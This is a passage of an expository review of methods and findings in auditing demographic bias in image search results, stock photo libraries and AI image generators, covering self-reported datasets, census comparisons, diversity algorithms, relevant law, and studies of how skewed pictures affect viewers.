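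Participants reported their own pronouns and ancestry. The researchers asked for pronouns because they preferred not to ask about gender. According to the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, participants had to name at least one region of ancestry, such as Africa, but could name several and add subregions, such as Western Africa. The woman with the Nigerian father and the Irish mother could therefore answer accurately. But someone who read her answer, "Western Africa and Northern Europe", still wouldn't know that she calls herself Black, or whether she thinks of herself as Yoruba or Igbo.

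*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists which facts came from participants and which from annotators. Participants reported both their natural skin tone and the one that appears in the photograph, which distinguishes their skin tone from the effect of the lighting. They could also choose to report a disability, and Sony publishes those answers only as totals. This protects participants' privacy, but it prevents outside evaluators from using the collection to study how well software handles pictures of blind people, for example.

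Hutiri and Hoag say that the researchers took answers about age and pronouns at face value, because nobody can check them against the picture. This seems right for identity. A participant could lie, but an annotator's opinion that someone "doesn't look African" isn't evidence that the participant was mistaken.

An evaluator can use FHIBE to test a face classifier by running it on the photographs and seeing how often its guesses match what the people in them say about themselves. Results for small groups call for caution. Dividing the collection by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone together leaves only nine pictures in the typical group, so a single mistake changes that group's error rate by eleven percentage points. The collection also contains relatively few older people, and everyone in it had to pass a short English test.

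Some stock libraries include an ethnicity box on the model release, which is another source of self-reports. A model who fills it in herself gives a better answer than a stranger could, but she has to choose from the library's list, on a form meant to help customers find and use her picture. In other cases, the photographer may fill it in for her. The answer will probably stay attached to the picture for as long as the library sells it, even if she would later answer differently.

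### Using jobs, surnames and places

Mucher and colleagues begin with facts about the real population instead of faces. American courts have long accepted that surnames, neighbourhoods and occupations can reveal racial discrimination even when nobody mentions race, because they correlate with race and so can serve as proxies (stand-ins) for it. For example, a bank that refuses mortgages in certain districts may be discriminating by race without asking applicants about it.

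The method applies this to image generators. The researchers choose an occupation, surname or place for which the US census publishes racial shares, insert it into a plain prompt, such as "A person from Baltimore", and generate 100 pictures. They label each picture by perceived race, then compare the shares in the pictures with those in the census using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences across racial categories.

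Suppose a town is 60 per cent Black, 30 per cent white and 10 per cent Asian, and the pictures are 40 per cent Black, 50 per cent white and 10 per cent Asian. The distance is (0.20 + 0.20 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.20, so a fifth of the pictures would have to show someone from a different category to match the town.

This method has advantages over asking for "a Black person" and inspecting the result. It shows whom a generator depicts when the user hasn't mentioned race, and it can reveal that a generator handles occupations well but surnames badly. It also gives a definite standard of comparison, although Mucher and colleagues don't argue that pictures ought to match the census.

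The method still relies on labels. Gemini assigns every picture to only one of five categories, including "Other", and its mistakes directly affect the measured distance. In the earlier example of a group with a true share of 10 per cent, a generator that matched the census exactly would appear to miss it by 0.025 under the first set of error rates and by 0.07 under the second.

The prompts also specify one person with a neutral expression, looking at the camera against a clean background, as in an identity photograph. Standard portraits make labelling more reliable, but they remove almost everything needed to judge how people are portrayed. If a generator tends to draw builders from one group at work and those from another standing idle, images from these prompts won't show it.

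Mucher and colleagues also test for sameness by converting each picture into a list of numbers and checking whether pictures of one racial group resemble each other more than they resemble pictures of other groups. The result can hint at stereotyping, but forty nearly identical portraits of a competent engineer would score as badly as forty nearly identical insulting ones.

### Varied results without labels

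If the aim is only to show a wider range of people, a search engine may not need to label anyone. Celis and Keswani give their algorithm a control set of 8 to 25 pictures of visibly different people. When a user searches for "CEO", the algorithm scores every candidate picture for how well it fits the query and how closely it resembles each control picture. It then picks the candidates with the best combined score for each control picture in turn. If the control set includes an older woman with dark skin, the results should include the picture of a chief executive who looks most like her, without the algorithm having to classify either woman.

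Celis and Keswani tested the algorithm on Google's image results for 96 occupations. The share of people whose apparent gender went against the stereotype of the job rose from about 30 to about 45 per cent. The share of dark-skinned people rose only from 16 to 17 per cent, perhaps because there were too few of them among the candidate images. The algorithm can run without labels, but checking whether it works requires them. Celis and Keswani could report these figures only because crowd workers had labelled many of the pictures.

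Whoever chooses the control set also shapes every page with their own idea of diversity. In *Generalized People Diversity*, Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues (2024) tried to base the choice on the perceptions of ordinary viewers. Their method, PATHS, starts from a Google model that turns any picture or phrase into a list of 1,408 numbers, with similar lists for similar things. The researchers fed it phrases such as "Buddhist doctor", changing only the adjective, and kept the twelve combinations of numbers that varied most. Then they removed what varied when only the location changed, as in "bride at the beach". This left a short list of numbers describing the person, with much of the influence of the background removed.

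Next, annotators chose the person who differed most from the other two in each of about 30,000 groups of three pictures. The researchers adjusted the twelve numbers so that distances between pictures matched these choices more closely. A search engine can then fill a page one picture at a time, favoring relevant pictures that are far from those already there.

Annotators compared the resulting pages with the originals. For searches about occupations, the share of pages they judged more diverse was 57 percentage points higher than the share they judged less diverse. For a method that used only skin tone and apparent gender, the gap was 31 points. On a second collection, with more varied people, the gaps were 54 and 42 points, though the unadjusted Google model did slightly better there than PATHS.

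In 100 groups of three, one person differed from the others in skin tone and another in apparent gender. The annotators picked the person who differed in gender 81 times. They also treated a hijab as a bigger difference than skin tone. An evaluator who gives gender and skin tone equal weight is therefore not measuring diversity as these annotators see it. But there were only eight of them, in Brazil, Ghana, India and the Philippines, and annotators in a country where most women wear a hijab might have chosen differently.

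PATHS scores images higher when the people in them look different from the others, which is worrying for the people shown. For the query "bride", it moved a woman in traditional Chinese dress and a woman in a wheelchair into the top nine. That page is better than one with nine similar brides. But a Chinese bride in a white dress, or a deaf bride, would add little to the score, so the method has the same bias as the company that improved its figures with wheelchairs.

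Both methods also fail to measure how respectfully a picture portrays the person in it. A picture of a female builder as a toy may be similar enough to a woman in the control set to appear in the results, and PATHS may count it as useful variety because it differs from the pictures of men. Filling the control set with dignified photographs might lead the algorithm to select more like them, but nobody seems to have tested this. Even a portrait almost identical to a good photograph could be disrespectful because of a caption, a prop or the wrong religious symbol.

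Even if everyone in a set of pictures named their own group and every label were correct, the evaluator would know only whose portrayals to compare. Somebody would still have to look at the pictures and judge how those people are portrayed.

### What the law allows

In the United States, the legal risk depends largely on who does the labelling and why. The Supreme Court has called it "patently unconstitutional" for institutions such as public universities to adjust their numbers to match the racial makeup of the community. Mucher and colleagues warn that a public school district that required an AI company to meet racial targets might also be unlawfully forcing the company to express a message. They argue that labelling pictures to investigate bias is different, because nobody gains or loses a benefit from it. They cite testers who pose as tenants to expose discriminatory landlords, and a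 New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring software. These analogies come from housing and employment, so how a court would treat an audit of an image generator is uncertain.

Some American states also regulate facial data. Sony didn't accept participants living in California, Illinois, Texas or Washington. Hutiri and Hoag don't explain why, but Illinois, Texas and Washington have specific laws on biometric data (body measurements that can identify people).

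The European Union's rules are stricter. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by inferred race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. A shop that scanned customers' faces to guess their race would break this rule. The ban doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as collections of images. A researcher who labels images to check whether a collection is balanced therefore seems to be exempt from the ban, but may not be if they took the images from the web without a legal basis.

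The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies even where the ban does not. It prohibits processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or certain kinds of research. An ordinary photograph doesn't automatically fall under this rule, but a record that labels an identifiable face "Muslim" probably does. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct.

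Testing for bias may therefore require data that the law protects. The AI Act partly resolves this problem by letting providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must follow safeguards, including deleting the data afterwards. Ordinary image search engines and generators usually aren't high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and models, which would cover companies that audit image generators.

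Both laws protect real people, so evaluators are mostly free to label a synthetic person who doesn't resemble anyone real. But if a generated face closely matches a real person's, the evaluator may be recording a guess about that person's ethnicity without knowing the person exists.

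## What have audits of image search and stock libraries found?

Most audits of image search count women and men. Researchers type the name of an occupation into Google, have crowd workers or software label the gender of the people in the results, and compare each gender's share with employment figures. Only a few have tried to measure how the pictures portray people.

### Women at work

Kay and colleagues' audit became the model for later ones. In July 2013 they downloaded Google's first 100 pictures for each of 96 occupations, and three crowd workers labelled each picture. The researchers kept only 45 of the occupations to compare with US employment figures. They dropped "hairdresser", for example, because too many of its pictures also showed a client, and "firefighter" because most of its pictures showed dark silhouettes in uniform, which some of the workers labelled male anyway.

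Their paper gives no figure for chief executives, although later authors quote one. Celis and Keswani, for instance, credit it with finding that women were 10 per cent of the chief executives pictured and 28 per cent of real ones. *Who's a CEO?* (2015), the University of Washington's announcement of the research, gives 11 and 27 per cent. Women were 25 per cent of the authors pictured but 56 per cent of real authors, and 64 per cent of the telemarketers pictured but half of real ones. These were some of the larger gaps. For nearly half of the occupations, the two shares were within five percentage points of each other, and Matt Kay said he was surprised at how good the results were, "just in terms of numbers".

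In 2022 Yunhe Feng and Chirag Shah, of the University of Washington, reported that the share of women in Google's results for "CEO" had risen to match employment figures, but fell when they added "United States" to the query. Improvement on one well-known query is therefore weak evidence that less scrutinized queries have improved too.

Other researchers have repeated the count. Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *An Image of Society*, compared image results with the American workforce of 2020, by race as well as gender. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, collected Google images for thousands of kinds of people, and 685 of these kinds matched an occupation in the employment statistics. They scored each occupation from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). The last row of the table gives their averages as percentages.

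| Audit | Year of the data | Women in the pictures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | 2013 | 45% | 50% of workers |
| Celis and Keswani | 2019 | 45% | 37% in the earlier pictures from Kay's study |
| Metaxa and colleagues | 2020 | 42% | 50% of workers |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | 2020 | 42.5% | 46% of workers |

The audits agree that pictures show somewhat too few women, but disagree on whether this has improved. Celis and Keswani found that the share of women rose by eight percentage points in about six years, while Metaxa and colleagues found little improvement on Kay's results. These findings could both be right, because if more women become lawyers, a search engine can show more women without narrowing the gap between its pictures and the workforce. The figures are also rough, since 40 per cent of Celis and Keswani's pictures ended up without a gender label.

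It is less clear whether search results exaggerate stereotypes, for example by showing a job that is 75 per cent male as 85 per cent male. Kay and colleagues thought they did, slightly, but their result narrowly missed statistical significance. Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) found that the results overrepresented men for most of the jobs it examined, and placed women further down the page for many. Yet its figures, as HR Dive reports them, suggest that the results did not exaggerate stereotypes, because one gender held at least 80 per cent of the positions in 38 per cent of the jobs but predominated in only 21 per cent of the searches.

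Fewer audits have counted race or skin tone. Metaxa and colleagues found that people of colour made up 16 per cent of the people in pictures of an occupation where they are 22 per cent of workers, which is about the average for the United States. Celis and Keswani looked at gender and skin tone together. For 35 of 96 occupations, Google's first 100 pictures included no dark-skinned person whose gender went against the job's stereotype, such as a dark-skinned woman in a job done mostly by men.

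### Neighbours, colleagues and politicians

Occupations are convenient to audit because governments publish statistics on them, but people also search for many other things. In August 2020, Guilbeault and colleagues downloaded the first 100 Google pictures for each of the 3,495 categories of people in a standard database of English, such as "physicist" and "neighbour". More than 6,000 crowd workers labelled the faces. Men outnumbered women in 62 per cent of the categories. In the average category, 57 per cent of the faces were male, whereas a similar measure of the language in Google News was close to balanced.

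Before the crowd workers saw a picture, software cropped each face to a tight square so they knew which one to label. The researchers got similar results without cropping. But the cropping also shows how little of a picture is needed for a head count. A woman in overalls pouring concrete and a woman in a bikini holding a jackhammer would each count as one female face.

For the newest large audit, *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026) searched Google Images for members of parliament as if from 56 countries, in each country's main language. They added the word "person" to the name of the chamber to avoid pictures of the building. Software then labelled the gender of about 58,000 people.

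In Google's pictures of parliaments, women made up on average 29 per cent of the people shown for lower or single chambers and 28 per cent for upper ones. Worldwide, women hold just under 27 per cent of parliamentary seats. A second audit, of 152,098 pictures from 11 countries, found a similar pattern. The share of women in the pictures was therefore far below their share of these countries' populations but close to their share of parliamentary seats. Whether that counts as a fault depends on whether image results should match the population or the parliament. Rohrbach and colleagues report both comparisons, which seems wise.

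Even the audit of 56 countries describes search results from August 2023, more than three years ago. The Google pictures behind the other large counts date from 2020 or earlier. Google can change its results at any time, so these figures are best treated as a record of past results.

In all of these audits the researchers also chose the queries. Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Perceptions in Pixels*, instead started from image searches that real people had made, and examined what people look for and how representative the results are in perceived gender, skin tone and age. A company could use that approach to find the bad results pages that many people see. But it would give little weight to rare queries, even though a rare query may be the only one that returns pictures of a small group.

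### Adjectives, faces and ages

Kay and colleagues also made one of the few direct attempts to measure how people are depicted. They took the first eight pictures of men and the first eight of women for each occupation and asked crowd workers how strongly they agreed that the person looked attractive, provocative, sexy, professional, competent, inappropriate, trustworthy or weird. These ratings are the basis for the finding that people whose gender is unusual for a job tend to look less professional.

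Kay and colleagues say they can't tell why. The pictures may have been worse, as with the female construction workers in skimpy costumes, or the raters may have thought that a woman with a jackhammer looked wrong whatever she wore. If the raters were prejudiced, a search engine that removed low-scoring pictures would remove pictures of competent women. Researchers could test for prejudice by photographing a man and a woman in the same overalls doing the same work. If she still scored lower, the raters would be at fault.

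Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Representativeness and face-ism*, measured how images depict people without asking anyone's opinion. Face-ism is the tendency to show men's faces and women's bodies. Researchers measure it as the face's share of the visible person, which is high in a passport photograph and low in a full-length one. In earlier experiments, viewers rated people with more prominent faces as more intelligent, ambitious and likeable.

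The researchers ran 240 automated browsers from London, Ohio and northern California on two days in March 2021. The browsers searched Google, Bing, the Chinese engine Baidu and the Russian engine Yandex for "person", "woman" and "man", and again with "intelligent" in front of each word. The searches returned about 30,000 pictures. Men were overrepresented in the results for the gender-neutral queries, and men's faces filled a larger share of the visible body than women's.

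Software can compute this ratio for millions of pictures, and the ratio captures something a head count can't. But it is an unreliable measure of respect. A police mugshot is nearly all face, so the pictures that Google returned for "three black teenagers" would have scored very high. A good photograph of a bricklayer at work has to include her arms, the trowel and some of the wall, so it would score low. The ratio is useful for comparing how two groups appear in a set of pictures, but not for judging a single picture.

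A count of women also misses age. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that women looked younger than men in pictures from Google, Wikipedia and several other sources. Crowd workers estimated the ages, and their guesses could be prejudiced, so the researchers also checked celebrities whose real ages are public. In one collection of Google pictures, the female celebrities were on average more than five years younger than the male ones.

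American census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. In the production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year examined, but Google's pictures showed the men as older. A seventy-year-old woman searching for scientists could therefore find many women in the results but nobody near her own age.

The researchers also say that the age gap is largest in high-status, well-paid occupations. But the correlation with status is only 0.08, so status accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation. The evidence for a general age gap is much stronger than the evidence that status explains it.

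### What the pictures do to viewers

Several experiments have tested how far such pictures change what viewers believe. In the one by Kay and colleagues, participants first estimated the percentage of women in various occupations. Two weeks later they saw a page of results in which the researchers had altered the mix of men and women, and immediately answered again. The published regression gives roughly this rule, in percentages:

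new estimate = 7.4 + 0.07 × share of women on the page + 0.80 × earlier estimate

Someone who had said 30 per cent would on average say about 32 after seeing a page with 10 per cent women and about 38 after seeing one with 90 per cent, a difference of less than six points. Kay and colleagues describe the effect as about 7 per cent, which is the weight of the page in the new estimate, not a shift of seven points. They didn't test whether the effect lasted.

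The 2024 experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues was closer to ordinary searching. They asked 423 Americans to look things up on Google. Some found and uploaded a picture of each occupation, others found and uploaded a written description from Google News, and a control group looked up things like apples and guitars. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men, on the scale from −1 to 1.

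People who had searched for pictures gave ratings that were on average 0.06 further from neutral than those given by the other two groups, or 3 per cent of the scale. The effect was much larger for some occupations. For example, people who had read about models gave the occupation −0.32, while people who had looked for pictures of models gave it −0.62. Reading descriptions made no detectable difference compared with looking up guitars.

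They also gave participants an implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone pairs men with science and women with the liberal arts. The picture group showed a stronger bias than the control group, and still did three days later. This is the best evidence here of a lasting effect, but it isn't strong. Psychologists dispute the test's reliability, the picture group didn't differ significantly from the text group, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

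Guilbeault and colleagues' 2025 experiment, with 459 participants, tested whether searching for pictures of workers affected guesses about their age. On average, people who uploaded a picture of a woman guessed an age for workers in the occupation about five and a half years lower than people who uploaded a picture of a man. The pictures can't be credited with the whole gap, because participants chose which picture to upload, and someone who already thinks of an occupation as young and female may choose accordingly. The control group, who had seen no pictures of workers, also guessed ages about two years lower for occupations they associated with women. After allowing for this, the researchers found that searching for pictures widened the gap by a further 0.84 of a year, which is a better estimate of the effect of the search itself.

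Pictures seem to influence viewers more when they know little about the occupation shown. Kay's participants already had a fairly accurate idea of who does which job, so there was little room for search results to change their estimates. Vlasceanu and Amodio showed people mock Google results for occupations that few have heard of. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, those who saw a balanced page were more likely to think that women mostly did the job, and chose to hire more women for it. The studies were small, with at most 137 participants each.

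Rohrbach and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 1,388 people, using search pages that underrepresented women or non-white politicians more severely than real ones did. Viewers underestimated those politicians' share of seats by roughly ten percentage points. People with lower estimates also gave such candidates a poorer chance of winning and felt that their own voices counted for less. Actual Google results roughly matched the makeup of the parliaments, so the experiments show only what a badly skewed page could do.

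These experiments used different questions and different amounts of exposure to images, so they can be compared only loosely. If the comparison holds, image results could do the most harm to groups that viewers seldom meet. Someone with a dozen female colleagues can discount a page of male engineers, but she may know nothing about nomadic herders beyond the page of images she is shown.

Viewers can also belong to the group in the pictures. In their second study, Metaxa and colleagues varied the share of women and people of colour in search results for an occupation and asked people what they thought of the occupation. According to Yamani and Baslyman's summary, the mix affected how interested people were in the occupation, how inclusive they thought it was and whether they expected it to value them. The viewer's race and gender mattered too, so an average over all viewers could hide the effect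 on the people a page leaves out.

### New pictures in stock libraries

If search engines return stereotypes partly because the web is full of them, one remedy is to make better pictures. In February 2014 Getty Images and Sheryl Sandberg's Lean In foundation announced a collection of photographs of working women. They objected to how existing stock pictures depicted women, arguing that sidelining women, sexualising them or putting them in supporting roles hurt their careers.

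Later collections involved the people portrayed more directly. In 2018 Getty launched the Disability Collection with Verizon Media and a coalition of organisations led by disabled people. The following year Vice published the Gender Spectrum Collection, in which the transgender photographer Zackary Drucker showed transgender and non-binary models at work, at home and with friends. Involving members of the group portrayed lets them object to a pose before anyone takes the picture, rather than only rate it afterwards.

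The number of pictures in a collection doesn't show whether it changes what people see. The audits of Google offer at most weak evidence. Women's share of the results was higher in 2019 than in Kay's pictures, which predate the Lean In collection. But by 2019 Google had updated its software many times, and many other photographers had been taking pictures. Stock libraries also supply only part of what Google shows, and personal blogs were the most common source of the pictures that Guilbeault and colleagues collected in 2020. A better test would track a library's searches and sales for a subject before and after new pictures arrived, and compare them with those for a subject that got no new pictures.

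Buyers' habits could undo some of the benefit. When Kay and colleagues asked people to choose one of eight pictures for a business presentation, they still preferred the gender typical of the occupation when pictures had similar ratings for competence and the other qualities. Suppose nine in ten workers in an occupation are men, and a page shows four men and four women who look equally competent. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, people would pick a man about six times in ten. If the library then ranked pictures by past sales, the pictures of women would move down the page.

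In the same experiment, the quality of a picture also affected the choice. A picture that scored one standard deviation above average for competence had about 1.6 times the odds of being chosen. Better photographs of female builders might therefore sell, at least against worse photographs of male builders.

Some buyers choose pictures that depart from the stereotype. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023) compares the people in job advertisements with the American workforce. For the jobs site Monster.com, women were 45 per cent of the people pictured in advertisements for engineers and 28 per cent in those for technicians. Women held only 13 per cent of engineering jobs in the figures that Kay and colleagues used. Advertisers' choices varied by occupation and over time, and some were still stereotypical in 2021.

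### What falls outside the data

Standard audit methods discard some of the pictures that would reveal most about how people are portrayed. Ulloa and colleagues left out every picture with more than one face, about 14 per cent of their collection. Kay and colleagues dropped occupations whose pictures mostly showed workers with clients or patients. Both had good reason, since it is hard to tell which label belongs to which person. But a picture of two people can show who is giving instructions or who needs help.

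The audits also miss people who don't fit their categories. Guilbeault and colleagues let crowd workers label a face "non-binary", then excluded those answers from the main analysis because they made up only 2 per cent. The software Ulloa and Rohrbach used has only the labels "male" and "female". Counts of gender, age and skin tone also leave out disability and religion.

Head counts are least useful when the query names the group, as in the search for "three black teenagers". Guilbeault and colleagues ran searches like this, such as "female doctor", for every category on their list and collected almost half a million more pictures. They could still compare ages, and the women again looked younger than the men. Nobody recorded whether the female doctors were examining patients or smiling at the camera with a stethoscope round their necks.

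The crowd workers who rated Kay's pictures of construction workers had to live in the United States and have a good record on the platform, but they didn't have to know anything about the people they judged. They could say whether a woman looked professional to them. A woman who lays bricks could have added that the model was holding the trowel upside down, or that the picture was accurate and the raters had misjudged it because they had never been on a building site.

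## What have audits of image generators found?

Someone auditing a search engine has to use pictures that other people have put on the web, but someone auditing an image generator can generate new ones. She can request a thousand pictures of doctors, then change one word of the prompt and request a thousand more. Audits of generators are therefore larger and easier to repeat, but they go out of date faster because companies keep replacing the models.

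### The first audits

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues studied an early version of Stable Diffusion in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022). They generated 100 pictures for each prompt, such as "A photo of the face of a software developer", and used a program to classify the faces. The program labelled 99 per cent of the pictured developers white, whereas 56 per cent of American software developers identify as white. It also labelled every pictured flight attendant female, although women are only a slight majority in the job.

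*Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) compared images from Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 with American employment figures for 43 occupations. Crowd workers labelled 50 images per occupation. The share of women in the images was within five percentage points of the real share in eight occupations for DALL-E 2 and seven for Stable Diffusion. In 72 per cent of the occupations, DALL-E 2's images showed no Black workers. For the prompt "person", 70 per cent of the people in DALL-E 2's images were men, while 66 per cent of those in Stable Diffusion's were women.

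Both audits assigned a race to people who don't exist. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this. They generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that combined words for gender and ethnicity in 68 ways, and used software to sort the pictures into 24 clusters by similarity. Then they generated pictures of people in 146 professions, without mentioning gender or ethnicity, and checked which cluster each picture most resembled. About 40 per cent of the profession pictures matched a single cluster, which consisted mostly of pictures from prompts for white men.

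They also looked at the fifth of professions with the most Black workers, where 22 per cent of American workers are Black. Only 4.5 per cent of DALL-E 2's pictures of these professions fell into clusters associated with prompts for Black people. The method isn't meant to identify anyone's race, but it still depends on what the generators produce when prompted for a Black person. If those pictures are stereotyped, a picture of a Black accountant who doesn't fit the stereotype may end up in another cluster.

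### One word for a person, two different people

In January 2026, Balestri tested two newer commercial models, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nicknamed Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. He gave each model four prompts that most people would consider interchangeable, adding only the word "photorealistic", and generated 400 pictures per prompt, or 3,200 altogether. He then used a program called DeepFace to estimate each person's gender, race and age.

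| Prompt | Women, Gemini | Women, GPT |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% |

A designer who works with Gemini sees almost no men, while one who asks GPT for "a human being" sees almost no women. Across both models, 61.5 per cent of the people are women, a figure that understates the imbalance each designer sees.

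The two models had similar results for race, with the program labelling 96 per cent of Gemini's people white and 97 per cent of GPT's. It found no Black or Asian people among Gemini's 1,600 pictures and no Middle Eastern people among GPT's. The average apparent age was 27 for Gemini and 32 for GPT, so an elderly Asian man would almost never see anyone like himself in either model's pictures.

The race figures are less reliable than they seem. For the prompt "a person", the average skin tone in Gemini's pictures was 5.1 on the ten-step Monk scale, around the middle, although the program used to classify race labelled nearly everyone white. Balestri attributes some of the darker measurements to blush and warm make-up on the women's faces, which his correction for lighting doesn't remove. The program's "white" category may also be very broad.

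Harvard student Gauri Sood found the same split with a different prompt, "a realistic image of a human", according to Harvard College's *Thesis Investigates AI-Image Bias*. GPT-Image-1, an earlier OpenAI model, mostly drew young white men, while Nano Banana mostly drew young white women. Sood then adapted a technique called verbalized sampling, in which a model lists several possible answers with their probabilities. The people became much more varied, so the models can evidently draw a wider range than they do by default, but most users just type a prompt and get the default.

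### Towns, surnames and jobs

It is hard to say how far wrong a model is when the prompt is "a person", because that prompt has no correct racial mix. Mucher and colleagues could compare their results with the American census. They ran prompts for 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames on three models: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, Google's Imagen 4 Fast, and Flux Schnell from the German company Black Forest Labs.

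On average, 31 per cent of Flux's and Imagen's pictures and 45 per cent of Stable Diffusion's would have to show someone from a different racial category to match the census. All three models generated too few Black people. Imagen was the worst, with only 172 people labelled Black in 15,000 pictures. It fell short of the Black share of the census for every prompt where that share was above 5 per cent. When the prompt was for a person from Baltimore, a mostly Black city, Imagen generated far too many white people.

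Stable Diffusion's images differed most from the census, partly because they showed too many Asian people, for instance as chief executives and actors, but they also had the widest range of skin tones. The people labelled Black in its images had an average lightness of 31.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), compared with 48 for Flux and 50 for Imagen. Lighting may account for some of that difference. Still, counting people by race would not distinguish a very pale Black woman from a dark-skinned one, so a company could bring Imagen's counts in line with the census without ever showing a dark-skinned Black woman.

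Mucher and colleagues mainly wanted to test their method. They chose fast, cheap versions of the models, so the results may not apply to the best versions. Their figures for Hispanic people are particularly unreliable because of the disputes over that label.

### Smiles, costumes and shabby offices

These two audits used prompts mainly for faces, so they can't show much about how generators portray people. Most evidence on portrayal comes from older models.

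*Smiling women pitching down* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,300 DALL-E 2 pictures of 153 occupations. The women smiled more than the men and more often tilted their heads down, especially in jobs done mostly by women. These differences were larger than in Google's image results. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) found the same difference in smiling in two later generators, DALL-E 3 and Ideogram. Both generators showed men as older than women, and tended to show professors as men and students as women.

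Pose can also differ by age and gender. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) looked inside generators for the features that produce skewed pictures. One was a face turned to the side, which was linked to both age and gender because it often appeared in pictures of older men, while women looked younger and more polished. *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (2024) found that DALL-E 3 was even more likely to draw men in stereotypically male jobs when it had to put two people in a picture than when it drew one person.

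Balestri cites a 2023 study by Sourojit Ghosh and Aylin Caliskan, who found that Stable Diffusion sexualised women from non-Western regions. *GLEaN* (2026) examined samples of the images used to train Stable Diffusion models and found nurses associated with dolls and sexualised costumes. Search results for female construction workers have much the same faults, so a generator trained on images from the web has many chances to learn them.

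Image generators also repeatedly depict poverty that the prompt didn't ask for. Bianchi and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's picture of an Ethiopian man and his car suggested poverty, while its picture of an American man and his car did not. When other prompts produced unwanted images of poverty, adding the word "wealthy" sometimes failed to remove it. Naik and Nushi asked two generators for an office in Ethiopia, and both produced one that looked much poorer than those found by image search engines, which had the advantage of drawing on photographs of real Ethiopian offices.

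Naming a group in a prompt can also produce stereotyped images of its members. Luccioni and colleagues noticed many stereotypical Native American headdresses in the images they generated. In *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), queer artists found that DALL-E 3 tended to depict queer people as young, thin, masculine and covered in rainbows.

Together, these studies make it very likely that image generators had serious faults in how they portrayed people between 2022 and 2024. They are weak evidence about the models in use at the end of 2026. The newer audits mostly count faces, probably because a program can do that in a few seconds, while a person has to interpret what a headdress or a shabby office means.

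### The same face again and again

Software can measure how much the faces generated for one group resemble each other. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, generated 1,000 pictures for each of six races with Stable Diffusion XL. They measured how similar each face was to the others of its race. White faces varied the most. Middle Eastern faces varied the least, with an average similarity of 0.61, where 1 is the highest possible. In the sample the researchers inspected, every Middle Eastern man had a beard and every woman seemed to be wearing traditional clothes.

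The measurements relied on a program trained to tell races apart, which might rate people of one race as similar even if they look quite different to a human. Mucher and colleagues instead measured similarity with a general face-recognition program. In all three models they tested, the people labelled Black resembled each other more than the members of any other group did. The problem therefore doesn't seem to be confined to Stable Diffusion XL or to one way of measuring.

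AlDahoul and colleagues also tested whether such pictures influence viewers. Participants who saw six bearded Middle Eastern men gave higher estimates of the percentage of Middle Eastern men with beards than people who saw no pictures. Those who saw six men with varied facial hair gave lower estimates. The results were similar for women's head coverings. The researchers describe the lower estimates as less biased, but the varied pictures were also selected, so they were no better as evidence of how many Middle Eastern men have beards. The experiment shows that viewers use generated pictures of people to judge what real people look like.

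It made no detectable difference whether the researchers said the pictures came from AI or an artist. This suggests that laws relying on labels may do little to protect the group portrayed.

### Beautiful strangers

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) audited 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026. These included GPT Image 2, Midjourney v8 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, all newer than most of the models in the other audits. The prompts asked for people facing the camera, such as a Nigerian female doctor or a German male cook. They combined 14 racial, ethnic and national labels with two sexes and eight jobs, though some left out one of the three, and none mentioned looks. The generators produced 51,300 faces.

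In one part of the study, 550 American adults rated the attractiveness of 1,374 generated and photographed faces on a scale from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.1. All 23 generators with enough rated pictures scored higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points.

The researchers also used three programs that estimate attractiveness. By the programs' estimates, the gap between Midjourney's faces and photographs fell by more than half between version 6 and version 8, but by human ratings it grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points. An audit that relied on software would have reported an improvement that people didn't see. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) similarly found in *BAFIS* that standard measures of gender and ethnic bias in five generators only partly matched users' ratings.

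The three programs did not all rank the same group of generated faces as the most attractive, but all three put the faces from "Ethiopian", "Black" and "Nigerian" prompts in the bottom three places, with the Nigerian faces last. The programs themselves may be biased, so Alvero and colleagues also ran them on photographs of real people. The main program scored white people 0.23 standard deviations above Black people in the photographs, but 0.61 above them in the generated pictures. A constant bias in the program can't explain why the gap was so much larger in the generated pictures.

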